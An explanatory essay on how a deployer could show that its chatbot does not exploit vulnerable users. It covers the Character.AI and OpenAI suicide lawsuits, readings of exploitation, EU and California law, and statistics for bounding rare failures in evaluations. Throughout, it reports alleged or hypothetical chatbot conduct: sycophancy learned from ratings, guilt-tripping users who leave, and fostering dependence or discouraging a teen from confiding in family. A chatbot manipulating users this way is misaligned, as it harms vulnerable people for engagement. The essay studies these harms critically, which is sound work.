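# What Evidence Could Show That a Deployed Chatbot Does Not Exploit Vulnerable Users

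## What it means to exploit a vulnerable user

Most people who use a chatbot want practical help, but some want company, emotional support or advice about their lives. Published estimates of how many do so range from 2% to 24%, according to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025). These users include children, people with few friends and people in a mental health crisis. The deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, may want to show that its product does not exploit them, or a court or regulator may demand that it do so. Whether it can depends first on what the claim means.

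In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's summary in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), her complaint alleges that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months, spent more and more time alone, and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version while his mental health declined. The judge assumed these allegations were true only to decide whether the suit could proceed. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed most of the suit to continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant,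 agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial had tested the allegations. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the court filings contain no admission of liability.

Garcia objected to what the characters wrote and to how the company had built the app, which did not confirm users' ages, gave the characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and offered no way to block indecent content. The judge allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. Later plaintiffs have put more emphasis on design. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the complaints treat some models' flattery and mimicry of human emotion as evidence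 that the company works to manipulate users and build dependency. Like Garcia's claims, these are allegations. Families' suits against OpenAI were still before a San Francisco court in December 2026, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### Exploitation and its neighbours

Philosophers usually start from the idea of unfair advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as using that person's vulnerability for one's own benefit. It adds that this is not always wrong, since a chess player may fairly attack a gap in the opponent's defence. For chatbots, exploitation means gaining attention, money, data or approval from a person's vulnerability, at that person's expense. A vulnerable user is someone whose age, isolation, illness or present crisis makes them easier to influence or harm. The gain normally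 goes to the deployer, as longer sessions, subscriptions or conversations to train on. Approval is the exception, because it consists of good ratings from users, which can affect how the chatbot later behaves.

"At that person's expense" implies a comparison with some alternative. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a sweatshop that pays low wages. Its workers may earn more there than they would elsewhere, but many people would still say that the owner takes unfair advantage of them. Similarly, a lonely man may be better off with a chatbot than alone, but worse off than he would be with the same chatbot without the features that keep him up until three in the morning. A deployer will tend to prefer the comparison with having no chatbot, because its product is more likely to look good. The comparison with a chatbot without those features is fairer for judging exploitation, because the deployer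 chose to include them.

Much harm involves no exploitation. The attorneys general also complain of poor tax advice, which can cost a user money without anyone gaining from a weakness. Influence is not always exploitation either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates manipulation from persuasion partly by covertness, meaning how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to change their behaviour or beliefs. A chatbot that openly urges a despairing user to phone her sister influences her at a weak moment without exploiting her. But covertness is hard to measure. Few users understand how any chatbot works, so much ordinary behaviour might count as covert, and people tend to say yes when asked whether a system changed them.

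Failing to help is also different from exploitation. A chatbot that answers a homework question and misses the despair in the next line has failed the user, but nobody has profited. The company may still be legally responsible. In the Garcia case, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that the mother had sufficiently alleged a duty to lessen a foreseeable risk, and a negligence claim of that kind does not require that the company gained. A deployer could therefore disprove exploitation and still lose the lawsuit. The distinction is less clear when the company benefits from the omission. If pointing users to human help ends the session, and the company has tuned its product for long sessions, a missing referral is more than neglect.

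The definition of exploitation used here does not require intent. Ordinary blame often depends on intent, and some definitions of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues review require it, though another requires only that the manipulator pursue an aim recklessly. But if the definition required intent, a company could clear its chatbot by showing that nobody planned the behaviour, and the main worry of Carroll and colleagues is manipulation that no designer wanted.

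### How a chatbot gets its behaviour, and how testers probe it

Engineers train a chatbot in two stages. A large neural network first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. People then score sample answers, and the engineers adjust the network towards answers that score well. Raters enjoy hearing that they are right, so the second stage can teach a model to agree and flatter, a known side effect that researchers call sycophancy. Dohnány and colleagues describe this as a proxy failure, because training improves thumbs-up ratings, which are only a stand-in for a person's long-term wellbeing.

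The deployer then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and is usually hidden from the user. It specifies such things as the character to play and the topics to refuse. Testers in this field often use simulated users and automated judges. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person with a given profile in conversation with the chatbot under test. An automated judge is a language model that scores conversations against written criteria, which lets testers grade far more transcripts than people could read. In a small demonstration, Dohnány and colleagues had one OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, play both sides of 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. The simulated users varied in paranoia, and the chatbots were instructed to respond in one of six styles. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. The result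 describes the model's behavior, and the researchers acknowledge that it reveals little about human minds.

### Four readings of "does not exploit"

A company that says its chatbot does not exploit vulnerable users can mean at least four things, and it can easily advertise evidence for one of them as evidence for all of them.

On the *design* reading, a chatbot does not exploit vulnerable users if its deployer has not built or trained it to gain from their weakness. The relevant facts are its training objectives, product targets and features. Under a test from Carroll and colleagues, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. The number of steps over which the system is optimised also matters, because it cannot addict anyone in a single step but could change a person gradually over many. Experiments have produced chatbots that single out susceptible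 users. But an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, since a system may never learn the behaviour that its training would reward, and it may reproduce manipulative passages from its training text without any reward. Outsiders can seldom check even the incentives. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compared technical documents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found little in them about how the companies protect individual users.

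The *conduct* reading is that the chatbot does not use manipulative or dependence-building behaviour in conversation, such as making a user feel guilty for leaving, insisting that it is human, or disparaging the user's friends. Emotional dependence here means needing the chatbot in order to cope and feeling distress when separated from it. Transcripts can show much of this behaviour, but not all of it. For example, "I'm here whenever you need me" is kind to someone recovering from an operation but may encourage dependence in someone who has stopped seeing other people.

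On the *effect* reading, not exploiting users means that they do not end up worse off. Most parents would care about this reading, and it needs a baseline and evidence about people as well as the product. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off on balance without it. They warn against using the person's starting point as the baseline, because people change anyway; a 14-year-old's mood will shift over a year with or without an app. Taking a chatbot away can also have effects. Nolan reported that when Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats, lawyers for the suing families worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect young users who already depended on the characters.

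Under the *difference* reading, the deployer's system does not exploit vulnerable users if it treats them no worse than others. This reading is closest to the everyday sense of picking on the weak, and to the EU's ban on certain AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. It is also the easiest to satisfy while still treating vulnerable users badly, because a system that treats everyone equally badly meets it.

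Suppose a companion app answers every goodbye with "Already? I was enjoying this." The app passes on design, because the engineers never rewarded long sessions and the line came from fiction in the training data. It passes on difference, because everyone gets the same line. It fails on conduct, because the line works through guilt. The effect depends on the user. An accountant on his lunch break closes the app, but a lonely 15-year-old stays another hour most nights and sleeps badly. If users like him greatly outnumber users like her, an average over all users may show no harm. Equal treatment therefore doesn't show that the app is free of exploitation, since the line benefits the company only when it works on a user's weakness.

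Strictly, exploitation requires a gain, a vulnerable user and a loss to that user, so a deployer could rule it out by disproving any one of these for every user. Evidence almost never does this, because averages, samples and test conversations each leave some users out. A gap in the evidence under one reading of exploitation is often visible only under another.

### Who is vulnerable, and when

Age is the most stable of the relevant traits and the easiest to define, but if an app does not check it, the operator may not know which users are minors, and many probably are. Nolan, who writes for *Fortune*, cites a July 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly. Experts told the magazine they were concerned because teenagers may not understand a chatbot's limits and because rates of isolation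 and mental illness among young people have risen sharply.

Loneliness varies in degree, and no official record shows who is lonely. Talking to a chatbot carries no risk of rejection and demands little of the user, which is comforting but also creates the danger. Dohnány and colleagues argue that socially anxious people may come to prefer chatbots to human company, and so lose both practice with others and the chance to have someone question their beliefs. They expect particular problems for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. They base their argument largely on known features of these conditions and acknowledge that there is limited direct evidence on how attributing human qualities to a chatbot affects belief.

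Crisis is the least stable of the three states, since it can begin and end between one login and the next. It covers suicidal thinking, a psychotic or manic episode, and the week after a bereavement.

These groups overlap. People with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, and isolated people tend to use chatbots more often and for longer. Sewell Setzer was, by his mother's account, a withdrawn minor who was eventually in crisis. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, make a similar claim against OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT cultivated a psychological dependence in him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson (2026). OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible. If risk is concentrated among users who are young, isolated and in crisis, a company that tests teenagers, lonely adults and adults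 in crisis separately will miss the people most likely to be harmed. Dividing users by whether they have each of these three traits gives eight groups, and the group with all three may contain very few people.

Studies can easily miss vulnerability that comes and goes. If a woman is in crisis on three days of the year, a study that examines her conversations on one randomly chosen day has a 3 in 365 chance, or about 0.8%, of observing a crisis. Among 10,000 such women, it would catch about 82. Longer observation helps, but if the deployer then compares "vulnerable accounts" with the rest, her three days in crisis are obscured by the 362 ordinary ones. Researchers also cannot easily recruit people during a crisis, and a study that screens out anyone at risk, for good ethical reasons, cannot observe the state it needs to study.

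The chatbot has a similar difficulty, since it must usually infer a crisis from what the user writes. Dohnány and colleagues point out that models work most reliably on language like that in their training data, and that the disordered speech of psychosis or mania may be unlike it. They also note that real conversations can last for days, while safety tests often use short ones. Over that time the chatbot's replies may contribute to the user's decline, so a person who was well at the start, and whom any screening would have rated low-risk, can be vulnerable by the end.

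## Who must prove what, and to what standard

A burden of proof sets who has to show something and how strong their evidence must be. Under most of the law that applies to chatbots at the end of 2026, a regulator or an injured user has to show harm or likely harm, and the deployer mainly has to show that it took reasonable care. None of the rules described below requires a deployer to show, before release, that its chatbot leaves vulnerable users no worse off. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that came close to requiring this, but the governor vetoed it.

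### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

To enforce Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, an authority must establish four things: that the company put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it; that the system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation; that its objective or effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour; and that the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* requires all four conditions to hold at once, with a plausible causal link between exploitation, distortion and harm. The authority does not have to show that anyone intended the harm or that it has already happened. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they are the fullest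 official reading of the article.

On that reading, a lonely 15-year-old is protected because of her age, but a lonely adult usually is not. The Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation. Disability means a long-term impairment, so an adult with schizophrenia would probably qualify, but one who first became suicidal this week probably would not. The Commission does accept that some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt, may count. A man who has just lost his job may therefore be protected when a recent widower is not, even if the widower is easier to exploit.

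Article 5(1)(a) may still protect lonely adults. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and one of the Commission's examples of psychological harm under that ban is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it. But the authority must then identify a banned technique and show that it appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, neither of which Article 5(1)(b) requires. Galli and Novelli propose a wider reading of 5(1)(b). They argue that people are vulnerable in every interaction with an AI system, to a degree that depends on the design, and that the words "specific social situation" could cover this vulnerability. Their reading would protect the widower, but it would also make nearly every user vulnerable, so the article's list of protected groups would matter much less.

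Under both bans, the European Commission considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. The test is objective, so a company cannot avoid responsibility by not checking for harm. Harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control does not count. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in his personal life. This example fits chatbots poorly because users often tell them about events such as a divorce or dismissal, so the deployer may have a record of the event it calls unforeseeable.

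### California's three bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. A company may offer such a chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services for users who express suicidal thoughts. From 1 July 2027, the company must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. The report must contain only the number of referrals in the previous calendar year and the protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts, responding to them, and keeping the chatbot from discussing them.

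Those reports will provide little evidence about exploitation, or even about crises. A company that reports 20,000 referrals may have many users, a sensitive detector or unusually many users in distress. If the figure falls to 10,000 the next year, crises may have halved or the detector may have got worse. The company does not have to report how many users it has, how many crises it missed or whether anyone contacted the service they were referred to. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but does not name any.

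Newsom vetoed the second bill, AB 1064, that same month. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. The list in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) includes encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, sexual interactions, and putting validation of the user ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. This test was demanding because a language model can produce almost any text at some low rate. If a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and encourages disordered eating in one per million, its maker can foresee about ten such conversations daily. Read literally, the bill would probably have barred minors from every general-purpose chatbot. Newsom gave a similar reason for the veto, saying the restrictions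 were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors.

The third bill grew out of a ballot measure on chatbots and children that OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, proposed in early 2026. They halted the measure after child safety groups and others objected, and legislators built on its framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Newsom signed the bill, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. The law replaces SB 243's special rules for known minors and leaves the crisis protocol in place.

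The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a deployer, from 1 July 2027, to complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment summarises the results and describes the methods of any evaluation of each harm the law covers. A deployer that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. The deployer must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. If it admits children, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. This list covers much of what the conduct reading of exploitation would forbid. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and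 only a parent can change these limits. When the deployer finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent, unless the alert would endanger the child, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.

Adam's Law does not set a safety threshold that a chatbot must meet. If a deployer's evaluations find a problem, the deployer may release the chatbot after reasonably mitigating the risk, and the assessment need not estimate how many children the remaining risk will affect. Earlier drafts were stricter. Under the June version, the assessment would have covered the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups and data from actual use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Summaries of successive drafts published by CalMatters (2026) also include a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk"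 of covered harm to minors, but the summary of the final law omits it.

The definition of harm leaves another gap, because it covers psychological harm only if the harm is severe, reasonably foreseeable and such as "a reasonable child" would suffer. It might therefore exclude a chatbot that upsets most children slightly but a depressed child badly, even though the law was meant to protect the depressed child. The law also requires tests with real children and parents only to find out whether families can locate and use the safety features.

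### Advertising claims and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before they make it. For claims about health or safety, it generally expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning tests or studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept as accurate. This standard comes from the agency's guidance and cases more than from any single regulation. If the FTC sues, the company has to produce the evidence it relied on, and the agency has to show that the evidence is inadequate. A deployer therefore needs studies before it advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers. The standard requires no evidence from a deployer that doesn't make such a claim, even by implication, so a cautious company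 may limit its claims instead of doing more testing.

The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. OpenAI set up an eight-person expert committee on users' wellbeing after an FTC inquiry into child safety, according to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* Such an inquiry makes companies produce evidence but sets no standard the evidence must meet.

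A family that sues has to show that its account is more likely true than not. In a product liability suit, it must generally prove that the product's design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused the injury. Causation is especially hard to prove after a suicide, because the family has to separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of illness and everything else in the person's life. OpenAI has made a similar point about the suits over ChatGPT, several of which a court has coordinated into one California proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that such cases involve many circumstances that first filings often leave out.

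California is a comparatively good place to bring such a suit. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about construction machinery, the state's supreme court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that manufacturers know most about the technical matters involved. If California judges apply this rule to chatbots, a deployer would have to defend a feature such as persistent memory or a flattering tone with evidence of its benefits to users. The family would still have to prove causation first. Adam's Law may help a little, because it requires a deployer that has alerted a parent to a threat of self-harm to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

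### Five standards, from weakest to strongest

These rules differ in how much they demand of the deployer, and the demands fall roughly into an order.

The weakest standard is *no known failure*, under which the deployer says it knows of no case in which its chatbot exploited a vulnerable user. A company that has never looked for such cases can truthfully say this, so the statement has value only if the deployer also describes how it searched.

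Adam's Law, ordinary negligence and, in practice, the EU ban require the deployer to have taken *reasonable precautions*. The deployer can show this with documents such as a risk assessment, a crisis protocol, and records of what it changed and why. Adam's Law also requires independent audits, whose results the lead auditor certifies under penalty of perjury. The auditor examines whether the company adopted policies and followed them, but a company can follow a good policy and still use a detector that misses half the teenagers in crisis because they write in slang. Evidence of precautions therefore supports a claim of non-exploitation better under the design reading of exploitation than under the effect reading.

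A deployer that must show its chatbot is *no worse than a stated alternative* needs evidence about outcomes. The alternative might be no chatbot, last year's version or the same chatbot without a disputed feature. US regulators clear many medical devices by comparing them in this way with a device already on sale. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. A regulator should fix the alternative beforehand, because a deployer that has seen the results can choose the comparison that makes its chatbot look best. Even then, a harmful chatbot can pass if it is compared with a predecessor that did at least as much harm.

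Under *harm below a stated rate*, someone has to define the harm, count it and decide how much is tolerable, and all three are contentious. In a letter on a parallel California bill, an industry coalition led by CalChamber (2026) called defining harm one of the most important and difficult tasks. It also worried that the required risk assessments might "imply guarantees against all harms". A stated rate would remove that worry, because the law would then explicitly allow some harm. But few politicians would want to publicly endorse the amount of harm a rate allows. A limit of one seriously harmed child per 10,000 users a year, for example, would permit 500 such children a year at a service with five million young users.

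*Shown safe before release* is the strongest standard, because nobody in the protected group can use the chatbot until the deployer has shown that it is safe. AB 1064 came closest to this standard. California already applies something like it to diagnosing or treating children, which a chatbot may attempt only if it is designed to do so and the US Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. Before release there are no conversations with the public to analyse, so the proof has to come from tests and trials. The standard also depends on what "safe" means. No chatbot will qualify if "safe" means that it can never cause harm, and any weaker definition requires someone to supply a rate or a comparison.

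The standards are ordered by how hard they usually are to meet. Meeting a harder standard does not guarantee meeting the easier ones, since a careless company can have a low rate of harm by luck.

### Who should bear the burden for minors

Most of the public argument is about the default for minors while evidence is missing. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media complained in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) that the state had lost a law that would have required companies to meet basic safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to minors. One argument for requiring safety first is that the deployer holds the conversation logs, decides which studies to run and profits from use. If others must prove harm first, the company has an incentive not to look for it. A later change to the product also cannot undo a child's death. In a statement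 to legislators, the bill's supporters added that companies choose to simulate intimacy and put market share ahead of children's wellbeing.

Those who want proof of harm before a ban answer that a ban harms people too. A teenager with trouble at home and no counsellor in town may have nobody else to ask at midnight. Newsom argued in his veto message that teenagers have to learn to use AI safely and cannot do so if the law keeps it from them. An industry coalition objected to the test itself in its statement on the California Legislature's bill. Ordinary weight-loss advice may help one user and encourage an eating disorder in another, and the chatbot cannot distinguish the two unless the user discloses the problem. Other critics, quoted in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), said the bill would have left companies and regulators to decide what is factual.

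Supporters of a bar can reply that the help to the teenager at midnight is also unproven. A chatbot that soothes her tonight may make her less likely to tell a teacher tomorrow, and a company that believes otherwise can end the wait by showing that it doesn't. They can also say that AB 1064 was aimed at chatbots that simulate a human relationship, not at homework help. The two sides disagree most concretely about whether those uses can be separated. The bill's definition included general-purpose chatbots that simulate such relationships, and the industry coalition said the companion could not be separated from the underlying model. If a company can switch off the companion features for minors and leave the rest, minors would lose much less from a bar than its opponents fear.

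Opponents can also answer the argument about data by saying that holding the logs gives a company a duty to open them but does not make its product dangerous. They can add that if minors may not use the product, no logs of minors will exist. Supporters can reply that companies test medicines in supervised trials before selling them. This only partly meets the objection, because a trial of a few hundred teenagers can detect common harms but will usually miss rare ones. A ban on minors that lasts until someone has ruled out rare harms could last indefinitely.

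The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is milder when a measure is easy to reverse. For example, a one-hour session limit could simply be repealed if it proved useless. Barring new minor users is easier to defend than removing existing ones, because a sudden cut-off carries risks.

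The argument from data is sound, but it supports a duty to measure and disclose more directly than it supports a ban. A ban is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the help it removes, and neither side has shown which is larger. But requiring proof of harm first is fair only if the people who must prove it can get the evidence, and Adam's Law does little to help them get it. The attorney general may obtain an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. The June draft would have given qualified researchers anonymised audit data, but the official summary of the final law does not mention such access. Until a lawsuit forces a company to disclose its records, a parent who suspects harm will often have little evidence beyond the child's chat history.

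## The statistics of showing that harm is rare

Suppose testers run 90 conversations between simulated users and a chatbot and find no exploitation in any of them. A chatbot that fails in one conversation in 100 would still produce 90 clean conversations about 40% of the time, so the result does not rule out rare failures. It does make a high failure rate unlikely, because a chatbot that fails in one conversation in ten would produce 90 clean conversations less than once in 10,000 attempts. A deployer that must keep harm below a stated rate can use the same reasoning to judge how much its clean tests prove.

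### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one conversation fails, and assume that the conversations are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no clue to the result of another. The chance that all n conversations come out clean is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 90 clean conversations, the bound is 3/90, or about 3.3%. The 95% refers to how often the method gives a valid bound. Whatever the true failure rate is, testers who follow the rule will set their bound below it at most one time in twenty.

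The rule became known in medicine, where doctors often report that nothing has gone wrong yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in a series of keyhole operations (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). Some analysts use a stricter version. The two-sided formula in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) replaces the 5% with 2.5%, which raises the bound for 90 clean conversations to 4.0%. A deployer should therefore state which version it used.

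Drug safety specialists also apply the rule separately to subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If the 90 conversations are split evenly among 30 kinds of user, each kind appears in only three. The shortcut 3/n is unreliable below about 30 tests, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate after three conversations without a failure. The testers could say that the chatbot fails in at most 3.3% of conversations with this mixture of users, but they could say almost nothing about how it treats a depressed user who has come to depend on it.

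Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that the rule gives a worst case when people often want a best guess, and that comparing worst cases can mislead. They suggest 2/(5n) as an estimate after a clean run, or about 0.4% for 90 conversations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the clean run with everything already known about the risk, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Both suggestions make sense for a hospital deciding what to do next. They are less suitable when a deployer must prove its product is safe, because the deployer would be supplying the prior knowledge while that safety is in dispute.

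### Tests that repeat one another

Testers often run the same scenario several times, because a chatbot's replies vary. The repeats are not independent. If a chatbot handles a manic user well once, it will probably do so again. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work of 1965:

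design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between scenarios rather than between runs of the same scenario. Suppose the 90 conversations consist of 30 scenarios run three times each, with a correlation of 0.75. Both figures come from SIM-VAIL, an audit described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Its correlation is for graded risk scores across nine chatbots, and pass-or-fail results for one chatbot might correlate more or less. With these figures, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5, so the 90 conversations carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3.3% to about 8%.

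Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that dividing by the design effect is an approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate. In this example, that model gives a bound of about 7%. Both methods give a bound more than twice as high as 90 independent clean results would.

Running the same scenarios more often barely helps, so testers need new ones. With 30 scenarios and a correlation of 0.75, the effective number of tests can never exceed 40, even if testers run each scenario a thousand times. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this, using school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates. Ordinary error intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when the problems were varied, but only 54% of the time when the same number of problems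 came from a few templates. A company that asks a language model to write 1,000 variations on ten scenarios about lonely teenagers has the same problem.

Repeating a test scenario is useful because a chatbot's replies to it can vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's top answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the model answered each one 10,000 times. A chatbot that passes a scenario three times may therefore still fail some user in the same situation.

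### Proving that a harm is very rare

Kaur calculates that testers need 299,572 independent tests without a failure to bound a failure rate at 1 in 100,000. A chatbot that fails on average once in 300,000 conversations is three times better than that target, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 474,000.

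Computers can generate that many conversations, but 300,000 independent situations are harder to find. One source is real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They aimed to detect any new misbehaviour occurring in at least 0.003% of cases, the bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. In their largest error, they predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 and later observed 35.2, mostly because the test environment did not match the live product. A large sample protects only against sampling error. Kaur points out more generally that without some assumption linking the test conversations to real ones, even a perfect score sets no limit on failures in live use.

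Angell and colleagues reduce the number of tests in another way, using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful replies become common, sample its replies, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered model. With 500 samples they could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000, so the technique could make rare failures practical to measure. But it estimates the risk for a given input, and the researchers found that harmless-looking rewordings could change that risk by several orders of magnitude. A deployer would still have to show that its test inputs resemble what vulnerable users write.

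### When the classifier makes mistakes

So far the arithmetic has assumed that someone can recognise a failure. In practice an automated judge or another classifier sorts the conversations, and it makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

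observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 0.25% of a million conversations, or 2,500. The estimate then depends on a property of the classifier that few people would think to ask about:

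| Specificity | False alarms | Real failures flagged | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | 0.17% |
| 99.8% | about 2,000 | about 500 | 0.06% |
| 99.75% | about 2,500 | none | 0% |

Lowering the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point cuts the estimate by two thirds. Below 99.75%, the formula produces a negative rate, which means the assumed specificity is wrong or chance has distorted the count. Estimates of distress among users fall in this range, including the 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

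Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when researchers tested residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies. Their revised estimate, before they weighted the sample to match the county's population, was that 1.2% had been infected. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, one reanalysis put the figure anywhere from 0% to 2.1%. The reanalysis allowed for a test specificity between 98.8% and 99.8%, and at 98.8%, false positives alone could account for the survey's result.

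A deployer can estimate specificity by having people label conversations and comparing their labels with the classifier's. By the rule of three, if the classifier raises no false alarms in 1,000 conversations that people have judged harmless, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is more than enough to explain all 2,500 flags. The deployer would need at least 1,200 such conversations without a false alarm to show that any of the flagged conversations were real failures, and a much larger sample to estimate how many were.

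*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the sample of conversations and the sample of human labels. In the paper's simulations, intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. The correction works even if failures are much more common among the labelled conversations than in ordinary use, so a deployer can choose difficult cases for people to label. But the judge must make errors at the same rates in both sets. If people label only adults' chats, the measured error rates may not apply to teenagers.

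Missed failures matter most when a classifier reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that automated judges of transaction agents, chatbots that complete tasks for customers, caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. If a classifier is known to flag one failure in five, 90 independent conversations without a flag put an upper bound of about 17% on the true failure rate, five times the bound for a classifier that misses nothing. If nobody has measured the classifier's sensitivity, those 90 conversations don't bound the true rate at all.

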